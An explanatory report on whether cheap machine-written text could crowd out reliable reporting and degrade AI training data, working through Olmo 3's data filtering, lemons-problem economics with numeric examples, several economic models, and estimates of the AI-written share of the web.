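# Will cheap machine-written text degrade the information that future AI models learn from?

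## What the claim says and how to test it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, much of which its developers copied from the public web. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce fluent text at almost no cost, and much of it goes onto the web. Checking facts and reporting news have not become similarly cheap. Several economists and computer scientists have argued that cheap text will displace reliable text, and that models trained on what remains will be worse.

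The argument draws on two earlier results. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that good sellers may leave a market if buyers cannot judge quality before paying, a situation known as the lemons problem. Machine-learning researchers have found that repeated training on earlier models' output can make a model less accurate or its output less varied, an effect known as model collapse. Neither result establishes what happens on the web, where publishers have reputations and developers choose what to train on.

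### How a language model gets its text

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes an archive of such copies about once a month, and many developers use it as raw material. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. A site can use a file named robots.txt to specify which crawlers may copy its pages, though compliance is voluntary.

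Developers throw away most of a raw web crawl. The Allen Institute for AI documented each cut for Olmo 3, a family of models it released together with the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Simple rules removed spam sites, very short and very long pages, repetitive text and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. A small program then scored every page for quality, and the developers dropped low-scoring pages and repeated some of the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. In the final mix, web pages supplied 76.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

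"Quality" here means only a high score from the scoring program, which learned what good text looks like from examples that included forum explanations and conversations with chatbots. A clear, confident page can therefore score well even if it is wrong or written by a model.

Training on this corpus, called pretraining, takes over 90% of the computing for the base model. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens. Its developers label well over half of these synthetic, meaning machine-written text that they made or selected on purpose, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. The last stage, fine-tuning, turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. The developers show the model example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from fine-tuning,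 so a change in the web may not show up in the finished chatbot.

The web text in Olmo 3 ends in December 2024, but *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers used Common Crawl up to October 2025 and filtered it similarly.

Machine-written text can also affect a chatbot's answers through retrieval, which is separate from training. When someone asks a question, a chatbot may search the web and base its answer on the pages it fetches, with no change to the model. A bad page can therefore spoil an answer without entering a training corpus. OpenAI runs one crawler for training (GPTBot), another for search (OAI-SearchBot) and a third agent that visits pages at a user's request (ChatGPT-User). A site can refuse the training crawler and still appear in search answers, while robots.txt rules "may not apply" to visits that a user starts. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*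 (2026) describes a failure distinct from model collapse, in which coherent machine-written pages, made to rank well, fill the search results that a chatbot relies on. Evidence of this failure does not directly show what later models learn.

### Who pays for reporting and reference works

News is expensive to gather and almost free to repeat. Economists call this kind of good a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) describes the newspaper as a "peculiar, but workable" solution. Reporting attracted readers, who attracted advertisers and usually paid for subscriptions too. This arrangement depends on people visiting the publisher. Search engines and social media had already taken much of that attention, and chatbots may take more, because a reader who gets the answer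 directly has less reason to follow a link. This is free-riding, which means using information without helping to pay for its production.

Other reliable producers have different sources of income. Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, points out that science is less exposed to lost visits than news because grants, licences and subscriptions support it, although the gap could narrow if AI assistants became the usual way to find all kinds of knowledge. Volunteers write Wikipedia and donors fund it, so losing visitors could mean losing future editors and donors. Taxes or licence fees fund public broadcasters, so a fall in traffic that could close a local newspaper might not affect their budgets.

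Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports, citing the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of respondents worldwide, and that 1% called chatbots their main source.

### The five steps

The whole argument needs five things to happen, each of which can fail while the one before it holds.

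| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheap text grows | Machine-written text takes a rising share of what people publish and read | The share levels off, or the text sits on pages that almost nobody visits |
| 2. Readers and platforms cannot tell it from reliable text | Readers trust both alike, and platforms rank and pay both alike | Readers return to, or pay for, outlets with a record of accuracy; platforms demote the rest |
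| 3. Reliable producers lose income and leave, or close their pages to crawlers | Outlets more exposed to AI cut reporting, or block crawlers, faster than similar outlets less exposed | Losses merely continue the trend from before 2022, or new income replaces them |
| 4. What remains enters training corpora | Finished corpora, after filtering, hold more poor machine-written text and less original reporting | Filters, licences and older archives keep the mix steady |
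| 5. Later models become less accurate, less varied or different in values, and write the next round of text | Models do worse on newer web text than on older text, with everything else held equal | Like-for-like comparisons show no loss, or a gain |

Step one is mostly about relative cost. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume that AI replaces labour in low-quality writing but only assists it in high-quality writing, so poor text becomes much cheaper to produce while good text stays expensive. That seems fair for reporting that still requires phoning people. It fits less well where the slow part was translating or searching documents. If AI makes careful work much cheaper too, the amounts of machine-written text and reliable text could grow together.

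The second step carries most of the weight, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model shows why. In it, producers choose how much true and how much false information to publish. Write ω for the share of readers who can tell the two apart, and θ for the cost of a false item as a fraction of the cost of a true one. If all readers value new information equally, the model's condition for a market with no falsehood reduces to

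ω + θ > 1.

Suppose 60% of readers can tell true stories from false ones. If a false story costs half as much as a true one, the sum of the two proportions is 1.1 and nobody gains by publishing falsehoods. If the cost falls to 30%, the sum is 0.9 and about 59% of new output is false, using the two economists' illustrative value for how attention grows with supply. At a cost of 10%, about 97% is false. These figures are examples, not estimates, and Li notes that the size of the effects is unknown without calibration. The economists acknowledge that the model leaves out reputation, which is a newspaper's main advantage over a cheap imitation. The model also sorts text by whether it is true, whereas much of the evidence sorts text by who or what wrote it.

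Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, describes a similar spiral driven by the cost of checking. An editor, reviewer or buyer inspects work only if the expected gain exceeds that cost. Once inspection is no longer worthwhile, good and bad work earn the same average reward, people with high costs leave, and the average falls again. Cao's concern is work that takes years of human learning, which is broader than factual accuracy, but the cases are useful because checking has continued in some and failed in another. Courts have fined or reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that a model invented, and lawyers now check. Clinicians still review machine-drafted hospital notes. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, an examination of 300 submissions for 2026 found at least 50 with fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers per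 paper had missed. The reviewers could have looked up any given reference, but there were too many to check them all.

Recognizing AI-generated material may not be enough either. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material and, Cao reports, says that disclosure does not limit a video's audience or earnings. Where a platform pays only for attention, labels do not reduce the incentive to produce cheap material.

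The third step, lost income, has at least two possible causes, which call for different remedies. Cheap machine-written text may compete for readers, as in the lemons problem, or AI answers may replace visits to publishers' sites. The second cause would hurt publishers even if every page were true and human-written. In the version of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model without falsehood, the supply of new information still falls when intermediaries take a larger share of attention. A publisher's loss of search traffic to AI summaries is therefore good evidence of free-riding but weak evidence that readers cannot judge quality. Closing pages to crawlers is a separate problem, because the reporting still reaches its readers but may not reach future models.

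How much of this enters training (step four) depends on selection. In an interview with Gioino (2026), *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*, Stiglitz said that opponents of vaccines post constantly while scientists publish one careful trial, and that today's AI systems cannot tell that the one article is enough. That would be a serious problem for a model that learned from raw counts. The Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates and included high-scoring pages more than once, so text that was common on the web was not proportionally common in the training data. But a hundred wrong posts in different words are not duplicates, and the quality score does not check facts. We can only learn which effect is larger by examining the finished corpus.

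Testing step five requires comparing two models trained in the same way, one on older web text and one on newer. The general progress of models between 2022 and 2026 cannot show that newer text did no harm, because developers also changed the amount of computing, the training methods and the synthetic data. Laboratory tests that train a model only on its predecessor's output cannot show that newer text does harm in practice, because no developer with access to the archives needs to train that way. Values need a separate test from accuracy, because a model's judgements can shift while it remains accurate about facts, and fine-tuning may undo the shift.

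### Strong and weak versions

The strong form of the claim is that the information market unravels and models get worse overall. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe how that could happen. Information goes out of date, so society needs a constant supply of it, and producing new information takes existing knowledge. If producers keep too small a share of attention, the only steady state in the model is zero, which they call "information collapse". A large temporary drop can also become permanent, since a society with little knowledge has trouble producing more. Their newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), adds that because AI models draw on human work, AI and human information production may fail together. This requires only that AI be good enough to ruin reporters' incentives but not yet good enough to do their job. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*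 (2026) builds the same dependence into a formal model, in which an AI system becomes more reliable as original producers supply more quality information. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article from a Harvard law and technology journal, predicts that AI-generated material will soon contaminate most of the internet and that training sets will stay contaminated because detection works poorly.

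If step five of the strong version came true and readers noticed, some of the traffic lost in step three should return. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet observe that AI errors currently slow the process, because people who cannot rely on a chatbot keep going to the sources. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) contains a similar correction, in which falling quality makes audiences choosier, which restores the reward for good work, so quality moves in cycles. This correction works only while audiences can tell good from bad, so it would fail if step two held completely. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) finds healthy growth in simulations with a moderate amount of machine-written text, and tipping points once such text dominates and people rely too heavily on AI answers. Stricter admission to the shared archive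 prevented most of the collapses. All of this is theory, and it mainly shows that unravelling is possible but not automatic.

Weaker versions of the claim limit the damage to some subjects, languages or recent events, and they seem more plausible from the outset. A proof in an old textbook is still valid, but if no reporter attended when a town council made a decision last week, no archive holds an account of it and no filter can recover one. Languages with few reliable pages are also more exposed, since the same quantity of poor text makes up a larger share of what a developer can collect. Average test scores could keep rising despite such damage, so a test has to report results by subject, language and date.

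A count of machine-written pages doesn't establish any version of the claim. Suppose the web holds a billion human-written pages and models add another billion. The machine-written share rises from zero to half, but all the human-written pages are still there. The new pages may have few readers, and some may be accurate or contain a person's own reporting, edited by a model. The machine-written share of a training corpus can also differ from that of the web, because developers filter what they collect and add other text. Olmo 3's main training mix kept about one in eighty of the Common Crawl documents its developers started with. They then added billions of tokens of machine-written text because their tests showed that it improved the model.

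## The economics of hidden quality, worked through with numbers

Hidden quality and free-riding both reduce a newsroom's income, so its accounts may not show which one is responsible. A worked example with prices and costs shows how much of each a reliable producer can survive.

### Akerlof's used cars

The theory of hidden quality starts with Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*. Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged the article to be probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. In its main example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is bad (a "lemon") but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so many of them don't sell. This lowers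 the average quality of the cars for sale, so the price falls too.

In the worked version, sellers own cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and they value each car at its quality. Buyers value each car at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1. Cutting the price to 0.5 removes the better half of those cars from the market, and the problem repeats. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth only 0.75p to a buyer on average, so nobody trades.

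Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, but noted that with money both sides can presumably tell a good coin from a bad one. The bad coin drives out the good one because both trade at the same value. YouTube requires labels on realistic AI-generated material but does not pay less for it, so it is closer to Gresham's case than to the used-car market, and a different payment rule might help.

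### The same argument applied to articles

Suppose a reliable article is worth 10 to its readers and costs 6 to produce, while an unreliable one is worth 2 and costs almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and the payment can be money or attention that advertisers buy. Readers who cannot tell the two apart pay what the average article is worth. If a share q of articles is reliable, this pooled price is

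10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q.

A reliable producer breaks even when the pooled price is 6, which means q = ½. With 60 reliable articles and 40 unreliable ones, the price is 6.8 and reliable producers make a small profit. If the unreliable articles double to 80, the reliable share falls to 43% and the price to 5.4. Reliable producers now lose money, although their 60 articles are as good as before. As they leave, the price drops further until it reaches 2. Readers would have paid 10 for a reliable article that costs 6 to produce, so society loses 4 on each one that disappears. Akerlof counted this loss among the costs of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

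In reality, some outlets have lower costs than others. Suppose there are 100 potential reliable articles with costs spread evenly from 3 to 9, and every other number stays the same. With 20 unreliable articles in the pool, about 93 of the reliable ones still cover their costs. With 50 unreliable articles, 50 do. At around 56, no price covers the costs of the producers it would need to attract, so the remaining 30 or so reliable articles disappear too. Reliable articles can therefore disappear slowly at first and then suddenly, and a market that has absorbed a lot of cheap text may still be close to collapse.

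The example changes a great deal if readers can correctly judge some articles before paying. If they can do this for a share s of all articles, good and bad, a reliable article earns 10 when readers recognize it and the pooled price when they don't. Its average earnings are then 10s + (1 − s)(2 + 8q), which have to reach 6.

| Share of articles that readers recognize | Smallest reliable share at which reliable producers break even |
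|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% or more | No minimum |

Once readers can judge the reliability of half of the articles, reliable producers stay in business no matter how much cheap text there is. Even if unreliable articles outnumber reliable ones a million to one, a reliable article earns 10 when readers recognize it and 2 when they don't, which averages 6. More unreliable articles can't push the pooled price below 2. So the volume of machine-written text matters much less than whether readers can tell which articles are reliable, at least until there is so much of it that they can't find the reliable ones.

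### Signals, guarantees and reputation

Sellers of good products have a reason to identify themselves, and *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when they can. In its main example, education can show an employer that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able workers find it easier to complete. If sellers of bad products can send a signal just as easily, buyers can't use it to identify the good ones.

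In a market full of cheap text, persuading readers that an article is reliable raises its price from 2 to 10. An unreliable producer would pay up to 8 to do that, while a reliable one can afford up to 4, the profit left after the cost of reporting. A signal therefore works if it costs the unreliable producer more than 8 and the reliable one less than 4. Detailed citations used to meet both conditions. A reporter who had done the research could add them for, say, 1, while inventing a convincing set might have cost a faker 9 in time and effort. A language model can invent them for almost nothing, so readers who rely on their presence will now pay 10 for an unreliable article. Cao makes the same point about formatting, argument structure and consistent style, which once took effort and which models now copy easily.

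A guarantee is harder to copy because it costs more for publishers who are wrong more often. Suppose publishers must pay 50 for every false article that outsiders expose, and outsiders expose one in five. A publisher whose articles are all false expects to pay 10 per article, more than the 8 it would gain. A careful publisher who gets 2% of articles wrong expects to pay 0.2 per article. Akerlof listed guarantees first among the institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality. Legal liability could serve the same purpose for text, although a publisher with no known address can avoid both.

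Good sellers may also be able to prove their quality. Lecture notes from MIT pair the lemons principle with a rough inverse, the full disclosure principle. If proof is cheap, the best sellers provide it, and buyers start to treat missing proof as a bad sign, so the next best provide it too. In the article example, proof is worth buying only if it costs less than 8(1 − q). A producer would spend at most 0.8 on it when 90% of articles are reliable (q = 0.9), and at most 4 when half are. An increase in cheap text therefore makes proof more worthwhile, and the lack of elaborate verification in the past does not mean that publishers cannot provide it.

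Some reliable producers don't need to signal their quality. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models a labor market in which employers differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Some able workers skip the costly signal because expert employers hire them anyway. A trade publication whose subscribers know the industry is in much the same position. The model also has several possible outcomes, some better for everyone than others, because workers' choice to signal and employers' use of expertise reinforce each other. A market might therefore stay in a poor outcome when a better one is possible.

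Repeat purchase is probably the most important way around the problem of hidden quality in news. A reader who cannot check today's article can still remember that last month's articles from the same outlet turned out to be true. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets customers retaliate against poor quality by not buying again. He also observed that chain restaurants cluster on highways, where most customers are from out of town and don't know the local restaurants. Someone who arrives at an article from a search page is more like those travellers than like a local, because they may not know the outlet.

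The strength of this incentive depends on the chance of exposure and how much the outlet values future income. Suppose readers trust an outlet and pay it 10 per article, of which 4 is profit. Fabricating one article saves it 6. If somebody exposes the fabrication, readers treat the outlet like any unknown site and pay 2 per article, which it can earn at no cost, so its profit on every later article falls from 4 to 2. If the outlet values income from each article at 99% of income from the one before, the lost future profit is worth 198, and honesty is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above about 3%. If it values each article's income at only 90% of the one before, because it publishes rarely or expects to close, the chance of exposure has to be above 33%.

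Reputation can protect reliable text even when readers are bad at judging individual articles, but only if unreliable work can be exposed and readers know whose work they are reading. AI answers can weaken the second condition. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet observe that an AI system blends several sources without making clear where each fact came from, and sometimes attributes to a newspaper things the newspaper never printed. The newspaper then gets less credit for its accurate work and some of the blame for errors it did not make.

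### When readers know what is reliable and still do not pay

Now assume that readers recognize every reliable article, which removes the lemons problem. An AI system reads the articles and answers people's questions, so a share d of the visits that would have earned money no longer happens. Each reliable article earns 10(1 − d) and still costs 6. Its producer loses money once d exceeds 40%.

At a diversion of 50%, an article earns 5, which is 1 less than it costs to produce, even when there is no junk. A perfect detector or a trusted quality mark would therefore not raise its earnings. A licence fee of at least 1 per article from the AI company would cover the loss, as would a public subsidy or subscription income that does not depend on visits. But a licence fee paid to every site at the same rate would not solve the problem of hidden quality, and might reward content farms (sites that publish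 cheap text in bulk).

AI answers reduce a publisher's income only if they cause a net loss of visits that earn money. An answer that replaces a visit from someone who would have blocked the advertisements costs the publisher nothing, and answers with links may bring in new readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite research on earlier news aggregators, which found that they both replaced visits and brought in new readers.

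The two problems also make each other worse. If cheap text is unlimited but readers recognize 60% of articles, a reliable article earns 6.8 on average, enough to keep its producer in the market. If readers instead recognize every article but AI answers divert 20% of paying visits, the article earns 8, which is also enough. With both problems at once, it earns 5.4 and its producer leaves. Someone who studied only one of the problems could conclude that there was no danger.

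Diversion also makes a good reputation less valuable. At d = 25%, a trusted outlet earns 7.5 on an article that costs 6, a profit of 1.5. If it published unreliable text instead and lost the same share of visits, it would earn 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 with no reporting costs. Above 25%, the outlet would make more money as a content farm, although it could still cover its reporting costs until diversion reached 40%. Some outlets might then stop reporting and publish cheaper content under the same name.

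The general argument about free-riding on information comes from finance. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), considered traders who can pay to learn something about what a share will earn. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so other traders can learn some of the news from the price without paying. If the price reflected everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay for research. But the price would then reflect none of that information, and somebody could profit by doing some research. Neither situation can last, so prices cannot reflect all costly information.

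The market settles somewhere in between because prices also move for unrelated reasons, such as changes in the number of shares for sale. This noise hides part of what informed traders know and lets them earn back their costs. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved, the part of the information that stays hidden is

1 − r² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where r is the correlation between the price and the informed traders' knowledge, a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of information, and n compares the variation that research can predict with the variation it can't. If a × c is 0.05 and n is 1, about 11% stays hidden. If research becomes twice as expensive, 22% does. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise would hide more, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

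In journalism, an AI answer acts like the price in this model, spreading information that someone else paid to discover. The better the answer, the less a reader gains from the original article. The comparison is imperfect because traders profit by acting on their information before others know it, while a newspaper has to show people its information to sell it. A newspaper does have a similar head start in the hours before other sites and chatbots pick up a story. The length of that head start matters a lot for breaking news and less for an investigation that people will read for months.

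### The model of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet put hidden quality and free-riding into one model. As before, ω is the share of readers who can tell true from false, and θ is the cost of a false item relative to a true one. The discerning readers judge perfectly, without effort or expense, and the rest cannot tell at all. New items add to society's stock of information, which loses relevance at a constant rate. Producers earn money only from visits, and AI and other intermediaries take a share λ of those visits.

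The condition for a market without falsehood, ω + θ > 1, comes from comparing what true and false items earn per unit of cost. A true item costs 1 and gets attention from every reader. A false item costs θ and gets attention only from the share 1 − ω of readers who are not discerning. True items therefore earn more per unit of cost if 1 > (1 − ω)/θ, which rearranges to the condition. If it fails, producers publish a mixture. True items do not vanish immediately, because as they become scarcer, discerning readers concentrate on those that remain and each one earns more. The mixture settles where true and false items are equally profitable.

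This test is stricter than the one in the article example, where it was enough for readers to recognize half of the articles. Reliable producers in the example can only stay or leave, while every producer in the model can also switch to falsehood with no later penalty. If reliable producers in the example could do that too, they would switch whenever readers recognized fewer than three-quarters of articles, however little junk there was at the start. That seems too pessimistic for an established newspaper, which would lose its reputation, but about right for an anonymous website.

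In the model, AI spreads information more efficiently, which lowers the cost of research but also reduces the advantage of knowing something before others do. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe the total stock of information as a pie and efficiency as the share any one person can use. When AI arrives, everyone's share immediately grows and people are pleased. If producers respond by producing less information, the pie then slowly shrinks, and people may end up knowing more or less than before. User satisfaction in the first years is therefore weak evidence about the long run.

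Diverted visits cause an unambiguous loss, which can turn into a collapse. In the version without falsehood, with the functions the two economists chose for their charts, the long-run stock falls by about a fifth when λ rises from 20% to 40%. When λ is just above 50%, the only possible long-run level is zero. These functions are illustrations, and others would put the threshold elsewhere or make the decline steeper.

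The possibility of total collapse depends on the assumption that new information becomes impossibly expensive, relative to its value, as existing knowledge runs out. In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, by contrast, scarcity makes information more profitable to acquire, which stops the decline. Their result seems plausible when losses are moderate, and the collapse assumption seems plausible when they are severe. If a region loses half its reporters, the remaining ones probably become more valuable. But it would be hard to start a newspaper in a region with no court records, archives or experienced reporters left.

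The model treats AI only as a change in technology, but competition among AI companies matters too. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopolist would avoid depriving the producers it relied on of the revenue they needed, because it would bear the loss later. Competing companies might not, since each would gain from taking more while all shared the damage. In that respect, a competitive AI industry could be worse for news than a concentrated one, unless law or contracts made the companies pay.

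Li proposes several changes to make the model more realistic. Quality would vary by degree, and readers would have some probability of detecting a falsehood. The number of informed readers would depend on how much time and money checking takes, which AI could raise or lower. Producers could also target the people most likely to believe them, which might deceive some readers who are generally well informed. Li would also separate validated outlets from the rest, because the two groups need different policies. Validated outlets would benefit from clear attribution and a share of AI revenue, while liability and limits on distribution would make deception more expensive for the others. In the article example, these policies correspond to lowering d, raising s and raising the cost of an unreliable article above zero.

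### Other models of cheap text

Howell and Potgieter (2023), in *AI-generated lemons*, applied Akerlof's argument to machine-written text soon after ChatGPT appeared. They looked at scientific journals and social media, reasoning from cases and the economics of institutions, and worried that a mass of very cheap text would crowd out better work. As a remedy, *AI-generated lemons* favours credible signals that a content creator is authentic. Such signals help readers learn who wrote something but are less help in judging whether it is true, because a verified human can be wrong or dishonest, and a careful outlet may use a model to draft its text.

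Zhang and Zhang's 2025 model adds a platform that decides how much to moderate and which kind of content to promote. Readers receive an imperfect signal of quality and can pay to check it. Checking makes the signals more accurate for everyone, but readers aren't paid for that benefit, so they check too little. The results depend largely on the assumption that AI mainly reduces the cost of producing poor content.

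A computer simulation of the theory used 100 producers and 300 consumers. When the cost of AI fell from 1.4 to 0.6, the share of attention going to low-quality content rose from 57% to 95%. Cheaper AI was also correlated with lower social welfare, but only weakly (0.17). Of the policies tested, a combined package produced the highest welfare, 2.3% above the starting point, but it reduced the share of attention going to low-quality content only from 77% to 75%. So even in this simulation, that share is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The simulated producers and consumers follow rules taken from the theory, so the results can show that the theory is coherent but are not evidence about any real market.

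*Generative AI and deceptive news consumption* (2023) models how a typical reader divides time between news and deceptive articles. In the model, early generative AI leads the reader to spend more time on deceptive articles and leaves the reader worse off, but past a certain level of quality, further progress makes the reader better off. If the model is right, damage seen in the first few years need not continue. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet warn of the opposite pattern, in which early benefits may not last.

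*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which human creators can still sell high-quality work. Consumers can see quality and differ in how much they care about it. AI content costs 5% as much as human work, but its quality cannot exceed 65% of the best human quality. People with modest demands buy AI content, people with high demands buy human work, and human work of middling quality disappears because it costs too much for what it offers. The harm from AI content comes from congestion, since everyone spends more effort searching as the amount of it grows. In the main calculation, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14% to 48%, mostly because AI serves people who previously bought nothing. Human creators keep nearly all of their customers, at a somewhat lower price.

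The path there is much rougher in a second simulation, which starts with 50 human creators. Nearly all of them leave soon after AI arrives, and about 18% of the original number eventually survive by moving to more creative work. This figure has almost no value as a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang chose the settings with an automated search that favoured human survival and penalized settings under which humans died out early. The effect on welfare is just as sensitive to the settings. More AI content always helps if people mind congestion only a little, but it eventually makes society worse off if they mind it a lot.

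Cao argues that a premium niche for careful human work is not enough. Hand-woven cloth survived industrialization as a luxury, and its scarcity doesn't make later cloth worse because new cloth isn't made from old cloth. Knowledge, however, goes into later research and the training of later models, so a smaller supply of careful human work damages what comes after it. Buyers have no reason to take that damage into account. The argument is stronger for investigative reporting and specialist research than for text that people read once and forget. Cao accepts that replacing humans may be efficient where AI output is as good as theirs.

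The formal part of Cao's argument is close to the article example. Good work costs more than the value of poor work but less than its own value, just as 6 lies between 2 and 10. Cao's rule for when checking is worthwhile can be written as

g × Δq ≥ c,

where g measures how reliably a check separates good work from bad, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c is the cost of checking. In the example Δq is 8, so a check with g = 0.5 is worth making if it costs up to 4.

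This short form leaves out the share of articles that are reliable, which Cao includes in a longer version. Suppose a perfect check costs 0.5 and an editor buys reliable articles, each worth 10, for 6. If half of the articles are reliable, the editor spends 1 on checks for each good one. If one in ten is reliable, the checks cost 5 and the total is 11, so the editor gives up. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than one in eight articles is reliable. A flood of bad submissions can therefore stop people from checking even if each check is as easy and accurate as before. Something like this has happened to cURL, a widely used open-source tool. In 2025, about 20% of the security reports submitted to it were AI-generated and only around 5% of all reports were valid. The maintainer considered ending the rewards for finding bugs.

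The editor in this calculation picks articles at random and checks them alone. A search engine or a library can check a source once for millions of readers, and a known author's work needs less checking. Cao lists reputation, subsidies and licensing among the things that may keep good producers in the market, but the formal model includes none of them, nor any way for good producers to return once they have left.

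### Where the models disagree

| Work | What buyers can tell about quality | What happens to reliable or human producers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and Potgieter | Little, without a credible sign of who wrote the text | Cheap text may crowd them out unless institutions respond | Reasoning from two industries |
| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | A fixed share can tell perfectly, the rest not at all | They produce less, and may stop altogether | Algebra with illustrative numbers |
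| Zhang and Zhang, 2025 | An imperfect sign, and the option to pay for a check | They lose attention as AI gets cheaper | Algebra and a simulation |
| Zhang and Zhang, 2026 | Everything, but searching gets harder | Most leave and an expensive niche survives | Algebra and a simulation adjusted so that some survive |
| Cao | Only what is worth the cost of checking | They leave, starting with those whose costs are highest | Algebra, with cases from several fields |

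Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether buyers can judge quality. If they can, as in Zhang and Zhang's 2026 model, good work sells at its own price and survives wherever enough people will pay it. If they can't, good work sells at the average price and its producers leave. Real readers are somewhere in between, and they judge some subjects much better than others. A sports fan knows by the evening whether a reported score was right, while someone reading about a new drug may never find out whether the report was accurate.

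Reputation matters nearly as much, but none of the formal models lets a producer build one over time. Newspapers, encyclopedias and journals have long relied on reputation to deal with hidden quality. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which concern about AI misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted sources. Models without reputation probably overstate the danger to established outlets, but they may describe new outlets quite well, because a new outlet has to survive at the pooled price while it builds a record.

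Reputation does not help much against free-riding, however, and in theory free-riding looks like the strongest reason for concern. The 40% threshold in the article example holds even if readers judge quality perfectly. It depends on how many paying visits AI answers take away and whether AI companies pay for what they use.

None of these works estimates its main quantities from market data. The 5% cost ratio in Zhang and Zhang's 2026 model is a rough figure meant to match conditions in late 2025, and the 2025 simulation uses assumed values. Cao's real cases show that checking has failed in some places, but they don't show that good producers left as a result. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet name three quantities that researchers should now measure: the relative cost of producing falsehoods, the share of readers who can recognize them, and the share of advertising revenue that intermediaries capture.

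## How much of the web is machine-written

The first step in the argument, that machine-written text is growing, is the easiest to measure, but published estimates of its share of the web for 2026 range from about 10% to about 50%. Researchers sample pages, usually from Common Crawl, and report the share flagged by a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The result depends on which pages they sample, whether they count human text that a model edited, and how often the detector is wrong.

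### What each study counts

The lowest widely quoted figure comes from the Pew Research Center. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last release, a detector found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of pages. But many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its launch, the share was 35%.

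The 35% figure covers only pages that carry a publication date in their code. These make up 10% to 15% of the sample, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on its method, so the figure rests on at most about 1,500 pages. They are also not typical of the sample, because news stories and blog posts usually have dates, while home pages and product listings usually don't. Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, for newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

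The highest figure comes from Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI-written articles perform. Graphite sampled 55,400 pages from Common Crawl for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026. Each page was an English article or list of at least 100 words, with a publication date and code identifying it as an article to search engines. Detectors classed 49.9% of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two years, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

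Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between Pew's and Graphite's figures to their samples. Pew scored every English page it collected, including forums and category pages, where people have less reason to write with a model. The figures also cover different periods. Pew's 35% covers everything dated since November 2022, including the first months, when few people were publishing machine-written articles.

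The machine-written share of all pages can be much lower than the share of new pages. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 human-written pages and gains 200 new pages a year, half of them machine-written. After three years, 300 of its 1,600 pages are machine-written, or 19%, although the share among new pages was 50% throughout. The share of new pages reflects how people write now, but the share of all pages is closer to what a reader or crawler encounters.

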